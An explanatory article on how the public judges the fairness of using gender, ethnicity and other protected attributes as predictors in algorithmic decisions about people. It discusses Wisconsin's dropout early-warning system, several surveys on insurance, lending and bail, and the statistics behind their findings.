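# Public judgments of gender, ethnicity and other protected attributes as predictors in AI decisions about people

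## What does it mean to use a person's gender or ethnicity as a predictor?

Schools, universities and employers use algorithms to estimate things about people that nobody can observe yet, such as whether a student will finish school or whether an applicant will do a job well. A *predictor*, which machine-learning researchers also call a *feature*, is a fact about a person that an algorithm uses to make such an estimate. Absences from school can be a predictor of dropping out. So can gender and ethnicity, but many people who accept the use of absences think it is unfair to use gender or ethnicity. Researchers have run surveys and experiments to find out how common that judgment is and what explains it.

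Dropout prediction is an everyday example. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2015 over half of US public schools had some kind of early warning system, software that flags students at risk of not graduating. The paper studies Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which started in 2012 and used more than 40 predictors, including race, gender and family income. The system is unusually well documented, though the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused it in October 2023 to consider what schools needed instead.

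### Two students with the same record

To build such a model, staff first pick an outcome to predict, here graduating from high school on time. They then give the software the records of past students whose outcomes they already know. (Wisconsin used the five most recent such cohorts.) The software looks for the combination of predictors that best matches what happened to those students, and applies it to current ones. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, contrast this with rules written by a committee, whose members argue about how much each criterion should count. The software sets those weights by predictive accuracy, so nobody in Wisconsin had to propose that being a boy, or being Black, should lower a student's score by a certain number of points. Staff still decide which facts the software may use, and the surveys measure what people think of that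 decision.

According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a DEWS score of 60 means that 60% of very similar students in earlier years graduated on time. The score therefore depends on which students count as similar, and the department used demographic attributes to find each student a closer comparison group.

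Take two invented students, Emma and Jack, who are about to start high school. They come from the same school, each missed nine days last year, neither has ever been suspended, and their test scores are identical. Suppose the past data hold 200 students with exactly this record, 100 girls and 100 boys, and that 86 of the girls and 74 of the boys graduated on time. A *blind* algorithm, one that does not get the attribute in question as an input, can only pool them. That makes 160 out of 200, so Emma and Jack both score 80. An algorithm that does get gender gives Emma 86 and Jack 74. (Real models rarely find exact twins. They estimate the same kind of difference from the whole dataset.)

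A twelve-point difference matters because schools act on labels, which depend on a cut-off. Wisconsin's cut-off was 78.5, with a margin of error of about 3 points either side of most students' scores. Students whose whole margin lay below the cut-off were "high risk", those whose whole margin lay above it were "low risk", and anyone in between was "moderate". Under that rule, the blind algorithm labels both students moderate, while the algorithm that uses gender labels Emma low risk and Jack high risk. The difference in their labels comes entirely from what other girls and other boys did in earlier years, not from anything Emma or Jack has done.

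In real data the effect can be much smaller, and it can run in an unexpected direction. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) predicted which students would leave a large US university within a year. They built each model with and without four attributes: gender, membership of an underrepresented minority, being a first-generation college student, and high financial need. Adding the attributes hardly changed accuracy (for online students, it rose from 75.6% to 75.8%). But among the 6,939 online students in the test cohort, it moved women up the ranking of dropout risk by about 50 places on average, and men down by about 88.

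That looks odd, because the men in that cohort dropped out more often than the women, 49.5% against 40.7%. One likely reason is that a model uses gender only for what it adds to grades, course load and the other predictors, and that can point in the opposite direction from the raw gap between the groups. Yu and colleagues also added all four attributes at once, so the shift isn't due to gender alone. So even when men drop out more often, giving a model access to gender won't necessarily raise the dropout risk it predicts for them.

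### Which attributes the law protects

Gender and ethnicity are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. The lists of protected attributes differ by place and setting. In US employment, they are race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age (40 or older), disability and genetic information, according to *Who is protected from employment discrimination?* from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). For students, the U.S. Department of Education's *Office for Civil Rights (OCR) Reading Room* lists race, color, national origin, sex, disability and age, but not religion. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list, prohibiting discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, ethnic or social origin, language, religion or belief, political opinion, property, disability, age or sexual orientation,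 among others. It binds only the EU's own institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* explains. People can change some of these attributes, such as their religion, language, political opinions and property, so an attribute can be protected without being unchosen. This matters when someone explains the public's objection to gender and ethnicity by saying that nobody chooses them. Institutions also sometimes use protected attributes. Wisconsin, for example, included race and gender in its scores for about a decade, as part of an effort to narrow graduation gaps between groups.

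### Three objections that are easy to confuse

Suppose Jack's parents complain about his high-risk label. What exactly are they complaining about?

They may be objecting to the predictor itself, believing that the school should not use Jack's gender whatever the outcome. This is a complaint about *procedural fairness*, which is the fairness of how a decision is made, including which predictors it uses. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a review of 39 studies by Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), found that computer scientists often use the term only for the choice of predictors, while social scientists also ask, for instance, whether decisions are consistent and whether anyone can revoke them.

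Or they may be objecting to the outcome. They may think that too many boys get the label, or that boys who would have graduated anyway get it more often than girls who would have. These are objections about *distributive fairness*, the fairness of who ends up with what.

Or they may object to a machine deciding at all. In that case they would still be unhappy with a score that used only attendance and flagged boys and girls at the same rate.

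Complaints about the predictor, the outcome and the use of a machine can be told apart by asking what change would satisfy the person. Removing gender from the model resolves the complaint about the predictor, unless other data stand in for gender. It may not resolve the complaint about the outcome, which has to be checked by counting who gets flagged. Giving the files to a school counselor resolves the complaint about machines, even if the counselor also expects boys to do worse.

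The Wisconsin system drew at least two of these objections. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, reported that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time, and that these false alarms were far more common for Black and Latino students. The Markup also published *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), in which Black students explained why the labels hurt. The title seems to be a protest against prediction itself, though a student who felt that way could just as easily have objected to the use of race or the number of false alarms.

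People can also make opposite complaints about outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues compared White and non-White students who had the same 80% chance of graduating on time. The White students' scores were around 35 and the non-White students' closer to 60, so a school that helped the lowest scorers first would reach the White students sooner. This is compatible with The Markup's finding, which concerns mistaken labels rather than students at equal risk. The injustice to Black and Latino students is that they get too many high-risk labels if the label stigmatizes them, or that they wait longer for help if the label is used to assign tutoring.

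Perdomo and colleagues estimated that changing a student's label from moderate to high risk raised the chance of on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may not have helped. It is easier to tell which score benefits a person in hiring, because all applicants want a high one.

People who object to the predictor can even favor the opposite policy from people who object to the outcome. Yu and colleagues found that adding the four attributes slightly lowered the risk rankings of groups with higher dropout rates, relative to other groups. They counted this as a small gain in fairness and concluded that universities should include the attributes. Someone who thinks it is wrong to score a woman by her gender can accept their results and still reject that conclusion.

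Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment for state-funded care that included a question about whether the applicant had any foot problems. The assessor entered "no" because the applicant was an amputee. A person reviewing the case could have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the form had no place to record the amputation. Some participants in interviews by Binns and colleagues, summarized by Starke and colleagues, objected more broadly and thought "the *very idea*" of an algorithm making important decisions from past data was unfair. Others thought algorithms were impartial by definition. In a survey by Helberger and colleagues, 54% of respondents expected AI to make fairer decisions than a human, and 33% expected the reverse. So we can't simply assume that people who reject gender as a predictor are hostile to machines.

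One more term belongs here. *Legitimacy* is the perceived right of an institution to decide in a given way, as distinct from liking the result. Jack might be glad of the tutor and still deny that the school had any right to pick him partly for being a boy. A rejected job applicant might hate the result and accept that the employer was entitled to reach it that way. (Philosophers and lawyers often use the word for whether a decision really is justified. Survey researchers can only measure whether people think so.)

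### How researchers measure the objection to a predictor

The most direct method is a rating scale. For *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) told 576 people in the US that judges in Broward County, Florida, were using a computer program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. Participants then saw ten predictors one at a time, each with a sample question from the real program's questionnaire, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was fair to use that information for the decision.

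This wording isolates the predictor fairly well. Respondents never learn how many defendants of each race the program would keep in jail, so they have no outcome to react to, though they may imagine one. Their feelings about computers in courtrooms can still affect their scores, but someone who dislikes the whole idea will presumably score every predictor lower, which should leave the gaps between predictors mostly unchanged. The order in which people rank predictors is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

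Average ratings can also obscure disagreement. Among the respondents recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site, personality got a mean rating of 3.87, close to the neutral point of 4, but only 10% chose 4, while 44% called its use unfair and 46% called it fair.

A *vignette experiment* asks people to judge short descriptions of cases whose details the researchers vary at random. Half the participants might read that a school scores Jack on attendance and grades, and the other half that it also uses his gender. Because participants are assigned at random, a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce is an effect of mentioning gender. Researchers can also vary whether a counselor or a computer decides, or who receives the label, to test the three objections separately. The weakness is that participants are judging a paragraph about a stranger. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues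 raise a similar worry about their own survey, that people may feel differently when they face an actual algorithm.

Neither method shows *why* people answer as they do, so some researchers ask for reasons in interviews or in a blank text box. In a pilot survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues instead offered eight ready-made reasons plus an "Other" box. Under 3% of respondents chose "Other", which the researchers took as a sign that their list missed little, though I would be a bit more cautious.

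People tend to pick from a list when they see one, so an open-ended question is a stricter test of whether the list is complete.

Ratings are far more common than the other methods. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which nearly 60% used surveys, 12.4% survey experiments and 8.4% interviews. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for judging the fairness of algorithms as of 2021. Of the 39 studies they reviewed, seven used a single question and 16 used existing scales designed for human decisions. Ratings of 3.1 in one study and 3.8 in another may therefore differ only because the questions were different. Most of the data came from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies were from the United States.

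All of this research records what people think is fair, which doesn't settle what *is* fair. Majorities have approved of plenty of discrimination in the past, and today's respondents often disagree with one another, as *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) notes of many earlier studies. Their judgments don't fully match the law either. In the bail survey, more than half of the crowdsourced respondents called five of the ten predictors unfair, and none of the five was a protected attribute. Biały and colleagues warn against confusing normative aspirations with empirical findings, which is easy to do here. Getting from "most people think it unfair to score Jack by his gender" to "schools shouldn't do it" takes a further premise, for example that public institutions should avoid methods that most of the people subject to them reject. Surveys can't establish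 that premise, though it may well be right.

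## How do people rate gender and ethnicity against other predictors?

When researchers ask about gender and ethnicity separately, people tend to rate both near the bottom, along with some other predictors. In a nationally representative survey, Americans thought it about as unfair for a car insurer to use someone's grocery purchases as to use their race. Most of the separate ratings are about insurance and lending. The survey closest to Emma and Jack's situation covered dropout prediction and hiring, but it grouped gender and race with age.

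### Students on dropout prediction and hiring

In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) surveyed 400 college and university students in the US. They randomly assigned each student to read about either an AI tool that decides whether they are at risk of dropping out of a course or a recruitment tool that decides whether to employ them. Both tools collect data from many sources, such as academic records, learning platforms and personal websites, and use it to infer further facts about the student.

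The study covered six kinds of inferred data: demographics, personality traits, emotional state, motivation, creativity and problem solving, and physical or cognitive impairment. Students marked how far they agreed with 14 statements about each kind of data they rated, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some statements are about the decision, such as that using the data can make it biased, inaccurate or inconsistent. Others are about possible effects on the student, such as stereotyping, harassment, manipulation or stress. One is that using the data is unethical, which comes close to asking about fairness, but most of the statements measure expected harm, and a student could expect some stereotyping and still think the school should use the data.

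Students agreed that almost all of the harms could follow from using demographics, emotional state or impairment, and they mostly agreed about as strongly for hiring as for dropout prediction. They expected personality traits to lead to bias, inaccuracy and stereotyping in both situations, but to the other harms only in dropout prediction. The two situations differed most for motivation and creativity. Students thought it harmful to use these to predict dropout but did not think so for hiring, which Gajavalli and colleagues call surprising. One possible explanation is that employers have always asked applicants whether they are motivated and can solve problems, whereas it is less familiar for a school to label a student unmotivated.

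The paper shows the overall averages in a chart and gives exact numbers only where groups of students differed. When the tool used demographics to predict dropout, women averaged 1.26 and men 0.87 on the statement about stereotyping. On the statement that it violated their privacy, women averaged 0.55 and men 0.15. So the students were much less worried about someone finding out their gender, race or age than about what a school would conclude from that information.

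### Do the 14 statements measure one thing?

Gajavalli and colleagues checked whether the 14 answers belong together with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer a set of questions. In its simplest form,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of answers. A value of 1 would mean that everyone's answers move in lockstep. For dropout prediction, alpha was 0.93 for demographics and up to 0.96 for other data, which is very high. Long questionnaires make high values easier to reach, however. With 14 questions, an average correlation of about 0.49 is enough for 0.93. Dropping any single statement left alpha the same or slightly lower.

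Gajavalli and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a smaller number of hidden variables that could explain the answers. One variable accounted for 52% to 66% of the variation in the dropout version and 50% to 61% in the hiring version. They conclude that the statements all measure one thing, which they call privacy harm.

That may be right, but simpler causes would produce the same statistics. All 14 statements are complaints, so students who simply dislike the tool, or who tend to agree with any survey statement, will probably agree with most of them. The study is therefore better evidence of which data students dislike than of why they dislike them.

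### The statement about control

The last of the 14 statements, "Use of [Attribute] is inappropriate since I have no control over [Attribute]," fits the set less well than most. For dropout prediction, Gajavalli and colleagues report each statement's correlation with the average of the other 13. The control statement had the lowest correlation, or tied for the lowest, for five of the six kinds of data. It was not the lowest for demographics, where its correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the statement about ethics, 0.75 for bias and 0.72 for stereotyping.

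Students accepted the statement for disabilities and tended to reject it for things they could work on, such as creativity and motivation. For impairment as a predictor of dropout, women averaged 1.02 and men 0.46. For creativity, women averaged −0.03 and men −0.42. For motivation, white students averaged −0.70 and non-white students −0.19. The paper plots the average for demographics but doesn't give the number.

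Even a high score for demographics would be hard to interpret, because the statement makes two claims. It says that the student has no control over the attribute, and that this is why using it is inappropriate. A student might think that nobody chooses their race, but that using it is wrong because of the history of discrimination. Many such students would presumably still agree with the statement, since it sounds roughly right, and the survey would then count them as objecting to the lack of control.

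Gajavalli and colleagues start from the premise that people may see some predictors, such as gender and ethnicity, as unjust because an individual has no control over them. The premise appears in their list of definitions, which explains why each harm is on the questionnaire. They took it from a 1980 book chapter by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal and the bail survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Their results don't test it for gender or ethnicity, so the paper doesn't show that people object to these two predictors because nobody controls them.

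The study couldn't have tested it for gender or ethnicity anyway, because it has no separate score for either. Students read that demographics meant information "such as age, gender, and race" and gave one answer for all of them. A student who objected strongly to using race but hardly at all to using age had to choose an answer in between. Starke and colleagues reviewed six studies of individual predictors and report that respondents considered race and political affiliation more unfair to use than age and health status. If the students felt the same way, the combined score understates their objection to race by an unknown amount.

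### Which students worried more

In the dropout version, women expected more harm from demographic data than men did on seven of the 14 statements, and more harm from impairment data on all 14. In the hiring version, Gajavalli and colleagues found no significant differences between women and men for any kind of data. Among students who read the hiring version, postgraduates worried more than undergraduates that demographic data would expose them to manipulation (0.81 against 0.32), cause them stress and reduce their autonomy.

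The paper lists no significant difference between white and non-white students in how much they worried about the use of demographics, in either situation. The non-white category combines Black, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander students, with only about 80 people in each version of the survey, so the survey could easily have missed real differences. The two groups did differ on other predictors. White students expected more stereotyping from the use of impairment to predict dropout (0.97 against 0.51). Non-white students were more doubtful that motivation is a reliable predictor of dropout, which Gajavalli and colleagues suggest may reflect a history of being called lazy.

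Five ways of dividing the students, six kinds of data, 14 statements and two situations make 840 possible comparisons. Gajavalli and colleagues say they corrected for the number of comparisons, but a few of the differences they list have p-values of 0.09 or 0.10, above even the usual threshold of 0.05. An isolated gap of a third of a point is weak evidence. The gender gap in the dropout version is more convincing because it appears across many statements and kinds of data.

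### Race, sex and grocery purchases

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, separates gender and ethnicity from each other and from age, which the studies of schools and employers do not. In February 2019, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,095 US adults about a car insurer that predicts who will file a claim and a lender that predicts who will fail to repay on time. Everyone considered both companies, in random order, and rated 16 kinds of data for each, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair).

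Kiviat told respondents that a bad prediction could mean a higher price or a refusal. She also told them that the company had done a statistical analysis and said that each kind of data helped it predict. This makes the survey a fairly tough test of objections to race, because respondents had been told that the company had checked whether race was predictive. Some respondents, however, refused to believe such claims about other data.

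Ten kinds of data appeared in both halves of the survey. These are their average ratings, from Kiviat's supplement:

| Predictor | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score or report | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Zip code | 2.58 | 2.37 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Sex/gender | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Social media use | 1.80 | 1.99 |
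| Race/ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Web sites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery store purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

Of the 16 predictors, race ranked 14th for car insurance and last for lending, while sex ranked 12th for insurance and 14th for lending. Accident history ranked first for insurance (4.07), and paying the rent on time ranked first for lending (3.97).

The order at the bottom doesn't mean much, because each average has a standard error of about 0.04, and race, web sites and groceries all lie within 0.07 of one another for car insurance. The gap of 0.26 between sex and race is too large to be noise. Many US states let car insurers set prices by sex, and Kiviat lists it among the major factors in those prices, so perhaps people have got used to it. In lending, the gap between sex and race is only 0.08.

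Ratings of sex and race also barely depend on what the company is predicting. Each changes by 0.09 between the two halves of the survey, while ratings of income, credit scores and speeding tickets each change by more than a point. For example, 75% of respondents thought it fair for an insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought it fair for a lender. This gives some reason to expect low ratings for gender and ethnicity in schools and hiring as well. However, the survey covered only two kinds of company, and both want to charge risky customers more, whereas a school might want to offer a tutor to a student at risk of failing.

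Even with averages this low, some respondents did not object. About three quarters called it somewhat or very unfair for lenders to use race, and the rest thought it fair or had no view either way. People disagreed far more about data in the middle of the list. When Kiviat asked about a device that records hard braking and sharp turns, 20% called its use by a car insurer very fair and 19% very unfair.

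Kiviat found no consistent tendency for the public to accept data about behavior more readily, which some sociologists had expected because companies can present such data as the result of people's own choices. Speeding tickets and bill payments were rated favorably, but grocery purchases, web browsing and social media were rated as poorly as race and sex. The law doesn't protect people from unequal treatment based on their groceries, and most shoppers have at least some choice about what they buy, so a low rating doesn't show on its own that people object to a predictor because it is protected or unchosen. Equally low ratings may also reflect different objections. Someone might rate both groceries and race "very unfair" because they consider using groceries silly or intrusive and using race discriminatory.

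### The reasons people gave

Kiviat asked respondents to explain some of their ratings in their own words. People who rated data as fair mostly said that it had something to do with the outcome. A few thought a correlation was enough, and wrote that if moving often really does correlate with accidents, an insurer may use it. Far more wanted a connection that made sense to them, which Kiviat calls logical relatedness.

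Respondents found such connections in two ways. Sometimes they compared similar situations, reasoning that a person who pays the cable bill on time will probably repay a loan on time too. At other times they treated the data as a sign of character. They argued that a good credit history shows that someone is responsible, and that a responsible person drives carefully. The argument from character applies to many more decisions, because a reckless or unreliable person could cause trouble almost anywhere. Relevance is also one of the eight properties in the model that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues built from their bail survey.

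Some people who rated data as unfair denied that there was any such connection. One said that missing a credit card payment, or even losing a house to foreclosure, has no effect on how safely a person drives. But the most common complaint was that the data group together people who don't belong together morally. Frequent moves can be a sign of eviction, but they can also mean a better job, a military transfer or a sick parent, and nobody can tell which from the number of past addresses. One respondent said of insurers who track driving at night: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer."

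In these answers, respondents mentioned control over one's life as one piece of missing context. They wrote that medical bills ruin credit scores, rising rents force people to move, and former spouses pay for childcare late. They were objecting to data that seem to record people's choices but may not. This objection is quite different from the claim that using unchosen attributes is always unfair.

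Kiviat distinguishes this complaint from a general dislike of judging individuals by group averages. Respondents had little objection to insurers using hard braking, even though this also means charging individuals for what similar drivers did before. They recognized that hard braking sometimes had an innocent explanation, such as avoiding a crash, but thought most hard brakers had something in common that the insurer could fairly hold against them. On this reading, people accept judgments based on groups if the members resemble one another in a way that deserves the same treatment.

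Both reasons seem to apply to gender and ethnicity too. The category "boys" groups Jack, who does his homework, with boys who skip class. It is also hard to explain why being a boy would make Jack drop out without relying on a stereotype about boys. The argument from character that justified using credit scores would therefore make things worse here.

This extension is a guess, because nobody in the survey explained a rating of race or sex. Kiviat asked everyone about past addresses and then about one of six other predictors, all concerning credit, driving or bills. A few respondents mentioned harm to minorities or the poor when explaining those ratings. That concern might well have been far more common if Kiviat had asked about race directly. Kiviat also gave respondents no information about who would pay more, so we can learn little from the survey about objections to outcomes.

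### Newer surveys that separate the attributes

Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults to rate the fairness of one-sentence examples of how an insurer might set a premium, on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, respondents rated using gender to set car insurance premiums as unfair, but they also rated most of the other examples as unfair, including using age and postal code. One of the few examples they rated as relatively fair was using a tracker in the car that records how a person drives.

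Respondents also said how logical they found each practice. They found using gender less logical than using postal code, the size of the town or age, on which they were neutral. Only the color of the car, whether the house number was odd or even, and whether it included a letter seemed less logical than gender. That fits Kiviat's finding that people want a connection they can understand. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also report a very strong statistical link between logic and fairness (R² = 0.84), but their regression appears to compare respondents with one another. If so, it shows only that people who find insurance pricing more logical in general also find it fairer, not that the perceived fairness of each predictor depends on how logical it seems.

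Respondents to the Dutch survey rated how fair it is for a life insurer to charge poorer people more on purpose. They were told that people with a migration background would pay more on average as a result. The average rating was about 2.0. This can't be compared directly with the rating of gender, because respondents were judging an unequal outcome, not ethnicity as a predictor.

A small pilot survey provides some evidence about race on its own in hiring. In *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues asked 50 Americans about an algorithm that hires online workers to label photographs. Respondents judged race and age separately, along with facts such as eyesight, arrest record and parents' income. They thought people had the least control over race and age, but they rated age, along with eyesight, among the most relevant to the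 job. Across all the predictors, fairness ratings followed relevance and were almost unrelated to control. A bundle like the one Gajavalli and colleagues used would hide that difference between age and race. Estornell and colleagues left race and gender out of their main experiment, which had over 1,400 workers, to avoid legal complications.

No large survey has yet asked about gender and ethnicity separately in both dropout prediction and hiring. Such a survey would be cheap to run and could use Gajavalli and colleagues' questionnaire almost unchanged, replacing "demographics" with "gender" for some students and "race" for others.

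### The same predictor, displayed differently

All of these surveys describe a predictor in a few words, and people might answer differently if they saw the data. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) tested this with 75 Americans, after excluding five who had failed both comprehension questions. Participants decided which predictors an algorithm should use in two scenarios, one about loans and one about convicts who might reoffend. Half saw the data for each predictor as a scatterplot, and half as a short written summary.

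Overall, participants included more predictors when they read the written summary, but the effect depended on the type of predictor. In the loan scenario, the summary roughly doubled the odds that they would include a predictor such as the size of the loan, and cut the odds for a demographic predictor by more than half. (These figures come from the statistical model's coefficients for participants who didn't see who had repaid.) In the reoffending scenario, the summary had almost no estimated effect on the demographic predictor, but with so few participants, the difference between the scenarios could be due to chance.

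van Berkel and colleagues suggest that scatterplots make differences between groups easier to see, and that this put people off. It's a reasonable explanation for the overall result, but it doesn't explain why people were *more* willing to include the demographic predictor when they saw a scatterplot. Some participants couldn't read the plots at all. One complained that "the graphs were incredibly difficult for me to decipher," and confidence was lowest among those who got scatterplots split by outcome.

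Age was the demographic predictor in both scenarios. Race and sex were only filters, which let participants view, say, the ages of male and female defendants separately, so the experiment didn't measure how much a chart would change anyone's view of gender or ethnicity. For the loans, van Berkel and colleagues had to invent the ages by rescaling applicants' incomes, because the real dataset had none.

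Differences in display, as well as in question wording, can produce small gaps between surveys. But display differences can't easily explain why race and groceries both got low ratings in Kiviat's survey, because respondents rated them in the same format.

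## Which properties make a predictor seem fair or unfair?

Race and grocery purchases can get equally low fairness ratings for quite different reasons. To find out what people object to, researchers can ask them not only to rate a predictor but also to answer questions about it, such as whether it is relevant to the decision, whether it is private and whether a person can change it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked questions like these in their 2018 bail survey and checked which answers went with a rating of "fair". Relevance mattered far more than any other property they asked about, including control. However, later work raises doubts about what people mean when they call a predictor relevant.

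### The eight properties

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues assume that people judge a predictor in two steps. They first assess its properties, then weigh those assessments to decide whether using it is fair. The model covers eight properties, which the researchers took mostly from law and philosophy.

Courts want evidence to be *relevant* and *reliable*, and they exclude evidence that the police got by illegally invading someone's *privacy*. The fourth property is *control*, which the paper calls volitionality. It comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should answer for their choices but shouldn't be disadvantaged by bad luck. Two more properties come from anti-discrimination law. They are whether using a predictor creates a *disparity in outcomes* that harms protected groups, and whether *group membership* can cause the predictor.

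The last two properties are whether the predictor can *cause the outcome*, here breaching bail, and whether using it can start a *vicious cycle*. For example, if judges lock people up for having friends with criminal records, more people will have friends with criminal records.

Jack's parents could apply the same list to his gender. They might say that the school records it reliably and that it's hardly private, but that Jack didn't choose it and that being a boy doesn't make anyone drop out. This is only an illustration, because the ten predictors in the bail survey didn't include gender or race.

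The predictors came from the questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Respondents recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site thought it fairest to use the current charges (6.38 out of 7) and the defendant's own criminal history (6.37). Substance abuse (4.84) and the stability of the defendant's job and housing (4.49) came next, then personality (3.87) and attitudes to crime (3.63). Neighborhood safety (3.14), the criminal history of family and friends (2.78), social life (2.70) and education (2.70) were rated lowest. Education and the criminal history of family and friends got almost the same rating, even though defendants have some control over their school grades and none over whether a parent was arrested.

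### Predicting a judgment from eight ratings

The main survey had two samples, 196 crowdworkers and 380 members of a survey panel that roughly matched the US population. Participants rated the fairness of each of ten predictors and said how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with a statement about each of its eight properties. The crowdworkers were more liberal (57% compared with 37%) and more educated, but both samples put the predictors in a similar order.

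Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns the eight ratings into a probability that the person will call the predictor fair:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₈x₈

Here p is the probability of "fair", each x is the person's rating of one property, and each b is that rating's weight. The researchers estimated the weights from a random half of the data and tested them on the other half, and did this five times. The formula correctly predicted about 88% of the crowdworkers' judgments and 87% of the panel's.

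For comparison, always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the crowdworkers' judgments, since the researchers counted neutral ratings as fair. So knowing the eight ratings helps a lot in predicting the ninth. Most of the formula's mistakes were on lukewarm ratings. It misclassified 36% of the "slightly unfair" ratings, but only 6% of the most negative and 1% of the most positive.

### How much each property counts

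The odds of "fair" are p / (1 − p). Each extra point on a property multiplies these odds by a fixed amount, called the odds ratio, because the formula adds up weights on a logarithmic scale. The odds ratio for relevance is 2.47.

Suppose Ana and Ben give neighborhood safety the same ratings on seven other properties, but Ana rates its relevance 3 and Ben rates it 5. Each point of relevance multiplies the odds of calling it fair by 2.47, so Ben's odds are 2.47 × 2.47, or about 6.1, times Ana's. If Ana's probability of calling it fair is 50%, her odds are 1 and Ben's are about 6.1, which gives him a probability of 6.1 / 7.1, or 86%. If Ana's probability is only 20%, her odds are 0.25 and Ben's are about 1.5, which gives him a probability of 60%, so the predicted answer is "unfair" for Ana and "fair" for Ben.

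These are the odds ratios for all eight properties. The researchers estimated them on both samples together, allowing for differences in how fair people judge things to be overall.

| Property | Statement that respondents rated (paraphrased) | Odds ratio per point |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to this decision | 2.47 |
| Causing the outcome | It can cause the person to breach bail | 1.29 |
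| Reliability | Someone can assess it reliably | 1.27 |
| Control | A person can change it by choice | 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | Belonging to a protected group can cause it | 1.03 (not significant) |
| Privacy | The information is private | 0.95 |
| Disparity in outcomes | Using it can harm protected groups | 0.95 (not significant) |
| Vicious cycle | Using it can cause a vicious cycle | 0.84 |

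An odds ratio below 1 means that people who agreed more with the statement were less likely to call the predictor fair. For control, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 1.25, so the link is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Moving across the whole control scale, a change of six points, multiplies the odds by 1.18⁶, or about 2.7. A one-point increase in relevance raises the odds by nearly as much. The survey therefore only weakly supports the premise about control that Gajavalli and colleagues took from it, and only for predictors other than gender and ethnicity.

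The figure for control may be too low, though, because each odds ratio compares people who gave the same answers about the other seven properties. Someone might think a father's arrest is irrelevant because the defendant had no control over it. The formula would then count the objection under relevance, even though lack of control was the underlying reason.

Neither of the two properties about discrimination had a clear link with fairness. That is surprising for a field that mostly studies discrimination, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rightly conclude that people also have other concerns. But the result doesn't show that discrimination hardly matters to people when the predictor is race or gender. The statement about group membership would barely make sense for these predictors, because it would amount to saying that Jack's gender is caused by his belonging to a gender.

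### Do people disagree about facts or about values?

People disagreed a lot about most of the ten predictors. To measure this, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used Shannon entropy, H, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers spread evenly over the options. They turned it into a score for agreement:

agreement = 1 − H / H_max

With three options (unfair, neutral, fair), H_max is ln 3, or about 1.10. The near-even split over personality (44% unfair, 10% neutral, 46% fair) gives an H of 0.95 and an agreement of about 0.14. Agreement was 0.78 for current charges, which nearly everyone called fair.

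The researchers then asked where the disagreement came from. People might see a predictor in the same way but give different weight to properties such as privacy, or they might use similar weights but disagree about what the predictor is like. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues think people mostly disagree about what the predictor is like, and they have three pieces of evidence.

Respondents disagreed about properties, especially those involving causes. Agreement stayed below 0.5 for every predictor on control, causing the outcome, vicious cycles and the two properties about discrimination. A formula with one set of weights for everyone predicted at least 80% of the judgments of more than 85% of the crowdworkers. When the researchers applied this formula to people's property ratings, the predicted judgments were about as divided as the real ones.

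If this is right, people can use data to help settle arguments about predictors, which might not be possible if they disagreed about values rather than facts. Biały and colleagues still reported this idea in their 2025 review.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues emphasize disagreement about causes, but by their own weights, one point of rated relevance counts as much toward judged fairness as about three and a half points on whether the predictor causes the outcome. Differences in relevance ratings should therefore explain more of the disagreement about fairness, unless people disagree about relevance because they disagree about causes.

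The more serious problem is that a relevance rating may not be a factual claim. If everyone used "relevant" to mean "fair to use", they would all appear to share the same moral reasoning, and every disagreement about fairness would show up as a disagreement about relevance. The survey results would look much as they do now, but more data could not settle those disagreements.

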